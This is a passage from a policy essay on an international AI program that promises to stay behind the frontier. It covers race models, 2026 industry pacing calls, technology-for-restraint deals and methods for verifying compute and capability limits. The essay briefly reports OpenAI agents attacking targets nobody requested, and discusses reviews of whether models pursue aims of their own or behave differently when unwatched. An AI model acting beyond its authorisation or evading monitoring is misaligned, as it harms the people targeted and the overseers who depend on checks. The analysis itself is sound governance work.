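| Narrowing the lead | Mostly removed, if the leaders believe the promise | Removed once the frontier is well above the ceiling |
| Demand for chips and staff | Remains, though probably smaller | Remains, though probably smaller |
| Readiness to catch up | Remains | Fades over time |

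### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of why a narrow lead might be dangerous. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

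Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that takes slightly fewer precautions is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. The teams settle at the safety level where this gain and loss balance, which is μ ÷ (*e* × *n*) for *n* teams, or full safety if that figure is above 1. Safety falls as the number of teams grows, because each team is less likely to win anyway and so loses less by taking risks.

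If every team knows the others' capabilities, the strongest team always wins and needs only enough speed to stay ahead of the second. Its safety level is the gap between the two teams' capabilities divided by *e*, again up to a maximum of 1, so the winner takes less care when the second team is close. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster when both μ and *e* are 1.

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
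|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

Nobody knows the real values of μ and *e*, so the percentages are not forecasts. Lower enmity reduces the risk a great deal. If *e* is 0.5 and nobody knows any team's capability, two teams take full precautions and the risk is zero, but adding a third team raises it to 33%. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high enough. In that case, the weak teams are the ones that take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

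Armstrong and colleagues do not consider a team that has promised not to win, but it is easy to add one to their model. If the other teams believe the promise, they choose their safety levels as though that team were not there. With three teams that know nothing about capabilities, the risk falls from 67% to 50%, the same as if the third team had never existed. So a joint program that holds back avoids making the race worse but does not slow it down.

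In the version with full information, the promise matters even less. Only the gap between the top two teams affects the winner's safety there, so a program that everyone knows to be in fifth place has no effect, whether or not it promises to stay behind. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are already close rivals, and the best Chinese open-weight model trails the public frontier by about three months. A program a year behind would not make any of them hurry. Its promise would matter only if it could otherwise compete for first or second place.

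A joint program could increase the number of serious competitors. If France, Canada and the other members could not have won alone, pooling their efforts turns several teams with no chance into one that might have a chance. Supporters could claim that the program follows the advice of Armstrong and colleagues, who recommend merging teams as the most helpful way to reduce their number, but in this case the merger would remove only teams that had no chance of winning.

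A follower-only mandate raises a different problem, because someone must measure and publish the gap between the program and the leaders. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, found that revealing capabilities can raise or lower the risk, depending on whether states turn out to be close together or far apart. The 2024 version of their paper notes that a state may give up the race after learning that it is far behind, while one that overestimates its rival may invest too much in speed. If the program is a year behind, publishing honest test results should therefore calm the leaders.

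A related model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) supports the mandate more directly. It describes when states deploy a risky technology before they know how to make it safe. In this model, if the competitors are only moderately hostile, the one behind does not use the technology unless it catches up with the leader. Middle powers such as Japan and Germany are American allies, so this case fits them fairly well, and a follower-only mandate would forbid them to catch up.

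### Do the leaders want to go slower?

If leading developers race only because they fear one another, as many of the people who run them say, they might welcome a competitor's promise to hold back.

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement about AI that automates AI research. It warns that progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing frontier AI development. Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

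The signatories asked for the means to slow down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the text calls for neither a stop nor a pause. OpenAI responded that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

In September, Amodei went further and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on common standards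 and limits on the rate of progress, and that democracies then seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Within nine hours, the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX and the co-founder of Google DeepMind had publicly backed the idea (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026).

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and OpenAI said it would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Neither company promised to slow down alone. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared them to do so and said that otherwise the whole thing was a bid for favourable regulation. His charge is uncharitable, but each company could indeed slow its own work without anyone's permission.

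Amodei's reason for not doing so is China. In a passage Berkowitz quotes, he argues that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian regimes, because otherwise Chinese projects will pull ahead. The same reasoning can help estimate what a joint program's restraint would be worth.

Suppose the American leaders stop for eighteen months, and a joint program twelve months behind continues at the leaders' old pace. Without a follower-only mandate, it catches up after twelve months and is six months ahead when they start again. With the mandate, it may catch up but not pass them. If the leaders stopped for only six months, the mandate would make no difference, because the program could not catch up in that time anyway. Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two", so the mandate could matter for a pause of that length.

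If American companies paused, a Chinese developer three months behind would catch up in three months. It might take longer if it relies on distilling American models, since it would have nothing new to distill. Either way, American companies would have to worry about China long before Europe. A joint program's restraint therefore adds little to a pause that China has not joined. If China did join, the program might become the nearest developer outside the agreement, which would make its promise to stay behind the frontier valuable.

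An agreement with China looks distant. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China called the proposal a "Cold War tactic". President Trump also turned down calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Instead, six American companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House at the end of September. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

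In early December the six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for technical controls in place by the end of January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). None of these commitments limits how fast they may advance. The leaders evidently want a slowdown that everyone joins, but so far nobody has arranged one.

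Researchers disagree about whether this is because each side wants to race or because each side expects the other to. The first case is a prisoner's dilemma, the term used in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A player in a prisoner's dilemma does best by racing even when it is sure the others will hold back, so promises achieve nothing without enforcement. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that states face a trust dilemma instead. If superintelligent AI would be decisive in war, trying to build it first could provoke an attack, and losing control of it would be catastrophic even for the winner. States that understand this prefer mutual restraint and race only if they believe others will, so each believable promise to hold back removes a reason to race.

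*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. But it also quotes Trump's declaration "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which is not how someone in a trust dilemma would describe the race. A government that thinks winning is worth almost any risk will not slow down because France and Canada have promised to stay behind the frontier.

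### Technology in exchange for restraint

The program might still be able to get something in return for holding back. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which a country that is behind gives up one line of research and the leader shares other discoveries with it. The paper is a draft, and its publisher, GovAI, still dates it July 2022 in its list *International institutions and agreements*.

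The model has two states, a leader and a laggard that starts a certain number of discoveries behind. In each period, each state decides whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause a failure that harms both states. Discoveries bring ordinary economic benefits. At a point neither state can predict, a discovery turns out to be transformative AI, which gives the winner a large, lasting advantage and does lasting harm to the loser. After each period's research, the state that is ahead may share some of what it knows.

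Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both race from then on. The leader benefits because it is certain to reach transformative AI first. The laggard gets a growing stock of technology without paying to develop it. Both suffer fewer failures, since only the leader experiments and the laggard receives only technology the leader has already tried.

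Paying the laggard cash not to race often fails, though it might seem simpler for the leader. While the laggard takes the money and does no research, it falls further behind, until it could not race effectively and the leader has no reason to continue paying. The laggard can see this coming, so it would do better to start racing shortly before the payments stop. The leader can see that too and would stop paying earlier still. If both reason backwards in this way, they never make a deal. A single large payment does not solve the problem, because the laggard could take it and race anyway.

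Shared technology avoids this because the laggard never falls further behind. It could resume racing at any time with as good a chance as it had at the start, so the leader always has a reason to keep sharing. Stafford and Trager find that sharing works and cash does not when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably still far off. In some other cases, only cash works.

Whether the laggard holds back also depends on the size of the gap. If ordinary discoveries bring small benefits, a state that is far enough behind will give up without being offered anything. If the benefits are larger, the laggard will always do research unless it gets a deal, and the gap may have to be neither too small nor too large for a deal to work. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the deal holds when the laggard is two discoveries behind. At a gap of one, the laggard would rather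 race, because it has a good chance of winning. At three or more, the leader would rather keep its discoveries to itself, because it will probably win anyway.

The stakes must also be high for a deal to work. When Stafford and Trager cut the harm from losing in this example to a quarter, no gap led to a deal, because the leader no longer feared a race enough to give something up to avoid one. And if ordinary discoveries are valuable enough, no deal can prevent a race at any gap. The benefits of ordinary AI progress are now large, so a joint program can expect either that a deal will require the right gap or that no deal will prevent a race.

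Stafford and Trager also relax the assumption that each side can see what the other is doing. In one extension, the laggard can do research in secret, though using its discoveries or suffering a failure would reveal the research. Some deals then collapse because the leader expects cheating and refuses to share, but others survive, for instance when transformative AI is a long way off or failures would do great harm, because secret research is then not worthwhile. In the other extension, the laggard cannot see whether the leader has made a discovery, so the leader shares discoveries on a fixed schedule. This can also work, but an unlucky leader may have nothing new to share, and the laggard cannot tell this from cheating.

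They take their real example from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to states that lacked it. Many of those states objected to being permanently divided from the states that had it. Several were close enough to building a bomb for their objections to count, and from 1967 the superpowers revised the draft to guarantee that civilian nuclear technology would be shared. The UN General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968. About 40 countries can now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so.

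Sharing civilian nuclear technology may not deserve much of the credit for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Alliances also protected many countries that had no bomb, and Stafford and Trager cite studies in which states that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* also reports critics' view that the policy did more harm than good. But one of the studies found that joining the treaty made a weapons program less likely, and another found that the prospect of civilian technology persuaded some states to join. The division between civilian and military uses is also less clear in AI than in nuclear power, because a model that writes good software for a hospital can also help to train the next model.

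### What a joint program could bargain for

A follower-only mandate fits this kind of deal well. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could share all its discoveries up to a certain date. The United States might, for example, share training methods once they were twelve months old, and the program would promise to stay twelve months behind. The gap would remain constant, as it does in the model. A ceiling fits much worse. The program would fall further behind each year, which would weaken its threat to resume racing, and the leader would eventually have no reason to keep its side of the deal, as with cash payments.

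But the program would need to be at the right distance behind the frontier. With roughly the resources of the European Future AI Initiative, it could not threaten to overtake anyone, so Washington would have no reason to offer anything in return for its restraint. Leicht's $500 billion project could make that threat, but it would also be the kind of competitor that a safety-minded founder wanted to avoid creating. There may be a distance at which the program's restraint is worth something to Washington and its progress does not cause alarm. Nobody knows what that distance is, and the members would have to reach it while spending heavily and insisting that they meant no harm.

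A promise to stay behind the frontier would reassure other countries most if members could not break it. But members can bargain with the promise only if they can withdraw it, because the threat of withdrawal keeps the leader sharing chips and methods. Founders who write an unconditional limit into the charter give up that leverage. If they want something in return, they should negotiate before committing to the limit, or make it depend on continued access to chips and methods. A conditional limit would reassure other countries less, so members would have to decide which benefit they wanted more.

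Several of the model's assumptions also fit a joint program badly. The model has only two players, so the laggard's restraint guarantees that the leader wins. The United States would get no such guarantee from a deal with Europe, Canada and Japan, because China would still be competing. The United States should therefore be willing to offer less in return, and it might even prefer a capable ally to a restrained one.

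Each side in the model also acts as a single decision-maker. The credibility of a joint program's threat to resume racing depends on its members' ability to agree on it, and a dozen governments might argue about the cost for a year. One member could also break the deal alone by passing shared methods to a national company. A new American administration could drop the arrangement, and US companies race one another as well as foreign rivals.

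The most serious problem is that private companies own most of what the leader would have to share. Stafford and Trager allow for private research if the state has some special control over who can use it, such as export controls. The US government has that control, but it can block a transfer much more easily than it can compel one. It could not easily order Google to teach a foreign competitor how it trains its models. The companies are also moving toward sharing less. Willison quotes Anthropic's call for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, and a joint program with staff from a dozen countries would add another place from which secrets might leak to China. The companies might be more willing to share methods for testing models and preventing accidents, which count as technology in Stafford and Trager's model and would make the program safer at little commercial cost.

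The US government can more easily offer permission, such as licences to buy chips or an exemption from orders like the one that switched off Fable 5 in June. Chip licences would be better for the program, because chips already in Europe would keep working if the United States stopped selling them, and members would keep some of their power to respond. Access to an American model is more like a cash payment, because it is useful while it lasts but leaves the program little better able to compete if it ends. Washington will probably find access easier to promise for that reason.

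## How could outsiders check that the limit is kept?

A joint program that promises to stay behind the frontier can expect little in return until others can check whether it is keeping the promise. Its members, its rivals and the public worry about different things, and the program cannot safely show them all the same evidence.

### Who needs convincing?

Member governments have the best claim to information, because they pay for the program and host its machines. Each will want to know that no other member is secretly using the laboratory to get ahead. They could see nearly everything, including training code, computing logs, test results and the reasons for approving each large run. The exception is the model's weights, because a ministry doesn't need its own copy to check the limit, and every extra copy increases the risk of theft.

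The US government will want to know that the program is not about to overtake American companies. If it has shared methods in return for the program's restraint, it will also want to know that none of them have leaked to China. The Chinese government will also worry about being overtaken, and may suspect that the program is really an extra laboratory for the Americans. The program could tell both governments how many chips it has, how much computation each large run used, and how its models scored on agreed tests. Neither government needs the program's code to judge these figures, provided it trusts the people who checked them.

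Members of the public can't inspect anything themselves, so they need an independent summary and an honest account of what it leaves out. When METR assessed AI research at Anthropic in October 2026, it had the right to disclose whether the company had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of an earlier review, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It didn't veto the review or redact anything, but a joint program's charter should give outside reviewers the right to publish without the program's permission.

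### How quickly must outsiders notice?

Outsiders must detect a breach early enough to respond before the program reaches the frontier. An annual inspection is adequate if the program's breakout time is five years, but if it is only two months, the program could finish a frontier model between inspections.

Founders can make a first estimate of breakout time from the number of chips. An H100 running at 40% of the peak speed given by Scher and colleagues does about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour. At that rate, a program with the European Future AI Initiative's allowance of 100 million GPU-hours a year could do about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year.

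Breakout time also depends on the size of a leading training run, which developers rarely publish. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, dates from 2025. A more current figure can be interpolated from *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), which puts GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and describes a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP as possible by 2030. Steady growth between those points gives roughly 2–3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for December 2026. The table uses the lower end, which gives a shorter and so more cautious breakout time.

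| Computing available | FLOP a year | Time to match Grok 4's computation | Time to match a leading run today (2 × 10²⁷ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million hours a year on H100-class chips | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 3.5 years | 14 years |
| The same hours on chips 2.3 times as fast | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 years | 6 years |
| 100,000 of the faster chips, rented full-time | 2.9 × 10²⁷ | 2 months | 8 months |

The faster chips are roughly equivalent to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. With its original allowance, the program looks harmless for over a decade, while the leaders' runs keep growing. If it rented a large cluster, that period would shrink to months.

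Even the longer times are too reassuring, because they assume that the program would need as much computation as the leaders did. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a program facing a fourteen-year training run could instead wait two and a half years for better methods, train for eleven months, and reach today's frontier in about 3.4 years.

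Distillation could save more compute. If it cut the requirement to a tenth, to take an illustrative figure, the rented cluster would match today's leading run in under a month. Followers have made larger savings, though not necessarily through distillation alone. Kimi K2.5, for example, slightly outscored Grok 4 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which the original allowance would cover in fifteen days.

Fifteen days underestimates breakout time. Kimi K2.5 matched a model that was half a year old, and its total leaves out the failed experiments and years of practice that made the final run work. A new laboratory would take far longer. But once a program has experienced staff and can rent a large cluster, its founders should plan for a breakout time of months and choose checks that can detect a breakout within weeks.

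### Counting chips and sites

Large data centres are hard to hide because they occupy a lot of land and use a lot of electricity. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100-class chips. They are unsure whether sites with 1,000 could be found, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to detect.

A hidden site with 1,000 chips would need about 160 years to match the computation used in today's leading training run, but five and a half months to match that used to train Kimi K2.5. Satellites and electricity records can therefore rule out a secret attempt to copy the leaders' methods at full scale, but not one that uses much more efficient methods.

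The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would cover much smaller groups of chips. Every group more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Governments would register the chips' location, type, quantity, serial numbers and connections to each other. They would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A joint program could adopt all of this now, since it requires inspectors and careful records but no new technology. Because the breakout time is a few months, the program should update the register more often than every 90 days.

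Many of the program's chips may be in public supercomputers shared with other scientists, so counting them shows only what the program could do. Rented chips are harder to check because they belong to someone else and may be on another continent. Belfield describes American rules requiring companies to report large computing jobs run for foreign customers in their data centres, but the program could rent from companies those rules don't cover.

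Auditors should therefore read the program's accounts as well. Even at $2 per chip-hour, which is probably too low for the newest chips, the eight-month rental in the table would cost about $1.2 billion. That is about as much as the European initiative's entire first stage, and it would be hard to hide among other expenses. A member government or a company could pay for the rental instead, so the auditors would also need to ask about donated computing time.

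### Logging computation

Public supercomputers usually record which project used which chips and for how long, because they divide up scarce computing time. The program could send these logs to an outside auditor every day. An auditor who doesn't trust the operator can compare them with the building's electricity use and heat output, and with the traffic between its chips. Scher and colleagues note that, with 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. Heavy traffic in a cluster supposedly used only to run finished models would therefore be suspicious.

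The records have to be very accurate. If an auditor can account for only 97% of the program's 100 million GPU-hours, the missing 3 million hours amount to 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to repeat the training of DeepSeek's V3.2. Most discrepancies will have innocent causes, such as failed chips and crashed jobs, but the program could hide a substantial training run among them.

Auditors could also send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, a proposal Belfield describes. A chip that did not respond in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use but not what it was computing, which makes the method attractive for a data centre that also handles medical records.

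Equipment that a rival government would trust takes longer to build. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) distinguish between monitoring features inside AI chips and separate devices elsewhere in the data centre, such as in its network equipment. They think developers could design and install separate devices in as little as several months of focused work. New features inside the chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to design them, make the chips and replace a large part of the existing stock. Inspectors would also struggle to prove that such a complicated chip had no hidden purpose. A joint program should therefore start with the separate devices.

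### Checking a declared training run

Logs show how much work the chips did, but an auditor also needs to know whether it was the work the program declared. Suppose the program declares a sixty-day run on 5,000 chips, which is 7.2 million GPU-hours, or about 10²⁵ FLOP. It might have spent half of those hours on a different and better model.

Inspectors can test the declaration by rerunning part of the training. The program saves copies of the model at intervals during training. Inspectors start from one copy and repeat the declared steps, with the declared data, up to the point where the next copy was saved. If the result isn't very close to that next copy, the declaration is wrong. Rerunning a small random sample would catch many false declarations without repeating the whole sixty days. Scher and colleagues include this method in their draft.

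Inspection would expose the training code and data, which the program would not want to hand to American or Chinese officials. Harack and colleagues propose a way to check the run without exposing them. During the run, the chips or network devices produce cryptographic commitments, which are short codes that can later show whether a file has changed without revealing its contents. The program then sends the encrypted files to a neutral data centre that both sides have helped to build and secure. Software there confirms that the files match the codes, checks them against the rules, and releases only the result. Inspectors could learn that the run stayed under its cap, for example, without seeing the training code.

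Some leading chips already support part of this through confidential computing, a feature that lets two parties run a calculation on private data and see only the answer. The neutral data centre is still a proposal. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* asked for help building tools for slowing development, which suggests they don't think the existing ones are good enough.

Harack and colleagues judge that states can already verify agreements to pool AI resources, because shared institutions normally tell their members how they use what they receive. They think rules about what data centres may compute can't be verified today, but could be after five years of serious effort. A joint program with a limit involves both kinds of agreement, so its members can have good assurance from the start, while rival governments may have to wait for better equipment.

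That wait might be shorter for a joint program than for a global treaty. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume difficult conditions, including training spread across many small sites and secret military uses. Members of a joint program who want to be believed can make checking easier by using a few sites, keeping military work out of them, and letting inspectors stay in the buildings. This would be slow and rather intrusive but would need no new chips.

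### Testing the finished model

Outside testers can check the model before anyone uses it. Such tests are the most direct evidence of whether it stays within the limit, and recent ones by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) show that the results can be clear.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts at the 32-step attack, which AISI estimated would take human experts 20 hours. AISI then built harder networks, the hardest of which had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models in its title broke into that network without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in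 all twelve of its runs, once in 5 hours 18 minutes for an estimated $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

If a charter banned any system that could break into a well-secured network without human help, a result like this would be strong evidence of a breach. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level, which covers novel attacks on hardened targets with little human direction.

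The program's lawyers could still dispute the result, because nobody was defending the simulated network and a setup error gave the models a head start. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking requests. Testing without safeguards is right for a limit on ability, because the program's own staff could switch them off too. The charter should specify in advance which test conditions count.

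The same test could help enforce a follower-only mandate. A model that fails where both Astra models always succeed is probably behind them at hacking, at least when the testers use the same setup. But such tests quickly become too easy. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected this one to last "for a lot longer". Once every new model passes, the test can no longer show which one is ahead, so the program would have to keep paying for harder tests.

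A failed test is also weaker evidence than a successful one, because test scores can understate what a model is able to do.

METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report shows how little an outside reviewer may be able to settle. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing aims of their own. METR's reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, agreed as their best guess, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because Anthropic's training or safeguards were convincing. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that METR's own methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

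That doubt greatly reduces the value of the agreement. Suppose a reviewer would report a low risk 90% of the time when the risk was low and 70% of the time when it was high. Someone who initially thought low and high risk were equally likely should be only 56% confident that the risk was low after reading a reassuring review. A joint program could publish many such reviews without reassuring its rivals much.

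The reviewers had worked only from Anthropic's internal report. A later METR team had much more access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The two reviews asked different questions, so greater access may not explain why the second was more critical. Still, a program that wants a favourable review to be credible should give its reviewers access to more than a written report.

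A capability limit is at least easier to check than the claim in the October review, because a tester can ask a model to break into a network and see whether it succeeds. No comparable test shows what a model would do if it believed nobody was watching.

### Asking the staff

A secret project would need staff, and some of them might reveal it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let inspectors interview researchers, keep track of where they work, and place auditors inside organisations that could do banned research. It would protect anyone who reported a breach in good faith, cancel secrecy contracts that prevented reporting, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Asylum may seem excessive for a laboratory in Paris or Toronto, but protection against dismissal and lawsuits seems reasonable. Researchers on temporary visas would also need to know that they could report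 their employer without having to leave the country.

Harack and colleagues note that governments can set up checks based on staff fairly quickly, but would not rely on these alone, because staff can lie or not know about a violation. A small team could train a banned model while hundreds of coworkers noticed nothing unusual.

The leading companies are now trying auditors who work on site. Amodei calls such evaluators "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments" and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks (quoted in SE Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Gyges thinks the comparison fails because METR is too small and too close to Anthropic socially, and because Anthropic could take away any authority METR has, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator.

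A joint program could avoid this problem more easily than a company can, because governments would write its charter. They could give auditors a fixed term, a separate budget and legal access to every site, and let an outside body appoint them, so that the program's director could not remove them.

If a staff member reported a hidden project, inspectors would need to get in quickly. The draft treaty allows 24 hours between the decision to inspect a suspected site and the inspectors' entry, during which officials may search people and vehicles leaving it. Those searches are enough to stop anyone removing a truckload of chips, but someone inside could still delete files or send a model abroad electronically, so the program should also keep tamper-proof logs at another location.

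### Behind systems that nobody else can see

These methods show what the joint program has built. Checking that it stays behind the frontier also requires comparing its systems with the leaders' best, which may be private. In July 2026, Anthropic's most capable model was an internal one, slightly better overall than Mythos 5.

The leading companies' secrecy about their unreleased models does little to undermine a simple promise to stay behind, because those models can only make the program's true lag longer. If the program publishes its scores, a leading company such as OpenAI can also run the same tests on its unreleased models and see how far ahead it is.

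The comparison becomes unreliable for the dangerous abilities that founders care about most. A public model may refuse to help with hacking or biology even though the company's internal version would do so well. If testers compared the program's unrestricted model with that public version, the program might seem to lead the world when it was a year behind. A fair test needs the leaders' models with their safeguards off, which only the leaders can provide.

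OpenAI gave AISI that kind of access for its network tests, so an institute trusted by both sides could run the same private tests on a leader's model and on the program's, and publish only whether the program was far enough behind. The companies could stop cooperating, so the charter should say what happens if they do. The safest fallback is to compare the program with the last leading model the testers could examine properly, although the program would then gradually fall further behind than the founders intended.

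A deal that exchanges technology for restraint is harder to monitor because it depends on the size of the gap, and the leader may be the only one who knows that. The United States could claim that its companies were barely ahead and ask the program to slow down, and Europe would have no independent way to check the claim.

### National projects outside the limit

A joint program could pass every inspection while one of its members broke the spirit of the agreement at home. For example, a researcher could help the joint laboratory find a better training method and stop when the model reaches its limit. The researcher could then move to a nearby national laboratory that has not signed the agreement and continue the work there, without anyone moving a chip or copying a file.

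If the six G7 members other than the United States redirected all 79,000 H100-equivalents they had in October 2025 and ran them at 40% of peak speed, they could match today's leading run in about two years, compared with fourteen using only the joint program's allowance. They would never stop all their other AI work to do this, and the chips are scattered across many owners. But a rival worried about a sudden change of policy will count every chip the members could redirect, not just those assigned to the program.

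The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft treaty, considers a similar problem with countries that stay outside it. Members might move banned research abroad or secretly work with outsiders. Even a few departing experts could make a large difference, because so few people can advance the frontier. The team proposes a duty not to assist, which would apply to people and organisations wherever they went. Members could not fund, host or equip banned research anywhere, or teach others to do it, and inspectors would check that nobody was using the coalition's chips remotely for such research.

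A joint program could adopt a milder version. Its members would declare every national project above a certain size, open it to the same auditors, and apply the limit to anyone who used the program's methods. Staff who left could work wherever they liked, but for a year or two they would have to report any move to another AI laboratory. Forbidding them to use what they had learned would be unfair and impractical, since they would still have that knowledge after leaving.

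Military projects will be the hardest to include. No defence ministry wants foreign inspectors in its data centres, and the draft treaty allows more automated and less intrusive checks at sensitive sites. If members exempt military work completely, they should say so and publish a rough figure for its computing power, because rivals will assume the worst about an exemption of unknown size.

### Members watching one another

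The joint program has an advantage over a national one because several governments would have people inside it. If France wanted to use the shared machines for a secret run, it would have to hide the run from German engineers, Dutch auditors and Polish researchers, whose governments had also paid for the machines. Members also compete commercially, so a government whose companies stood to lose from the run would have strong reason to complain.

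This works well against one member cheating the others, but much less well if all the members want to break the limit, because they all benefit from keeping quiet. Having more members still helps a little. If each of seven governments independently had a 20% chance each year of exposing a secret project, through a leak, a change of government or a crisis of conscience, the chance that at least one would do so is 79%. The true chance is lower if the same fear has persuaded all seven to keep the secret, and exposure could come too late if the breakout time is less than a year.

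The members' reports are therefore good evidence about other members but weaker evidence about the group as a whole. The program could strengthen the evidence about the group by recruiting some inspectors from a non-member country that would get no access to the finished model.

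## Did earlier promises of this kind last?

Inspectors can show whether a joint program is keeping its limit this year, but rivals will also want to know whether its members will still accept the limit in ten years. The best evidence is how governments and companies have treated similar promises. No well-known joint program has promised to stay behind the leaders in its field, so every comparison is loose. But some programs have ruled out certain uses of their technology, some states have accepted fewer or weaker weapons than their rivals had, and two leading AI companies have committed in writing to forms of restraint.

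### Joint programs with forbidden uses

Urenco is the closest match as an institution. In March 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed a treaty in the Dutch town of Almelo to develop gas centrifuges together. Gas centrifuges are fast-spinning cylinders that enrich uranium by raising the share of the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Most nuclear power stations need a share of 3–5%, while weapons designers prefer about 90%. The same kind of machine can produce both, so the three governments were building a civilian industry that could also have supplied a bomb program.

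*Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (HMSO, 1971), the British government's printing of the treaty, contains two promises about weapons. The governments promised that nothing from the collaboration would help a state without nuclear weapons to acquire them, and that their joint companies would not produce weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons. The partners accepted these limits voluntarily. They gave up little, because Britain already had nuclear weapons, West Germany had renounced making them in 1954, and the Netherlands was not seeking any.

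The treaty relies on inspectors who already had other duties. Euratom, the European nuclear agency, checks the continental plants, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adds its own safeguards. Britain began with a national accounting system. The partners also visit one another. A joint committee with one representative from each government decides on safeguards, secrecy, exports and foreign licences. Its decisions must be unanimous, so each government has a veto.

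The treaty also restricts national projects. No partner may exploit centrifuges commercially outside the collaboration. A partner that wants to start new commercial research must first offer the work to the joint companies, which have four months to accept it.

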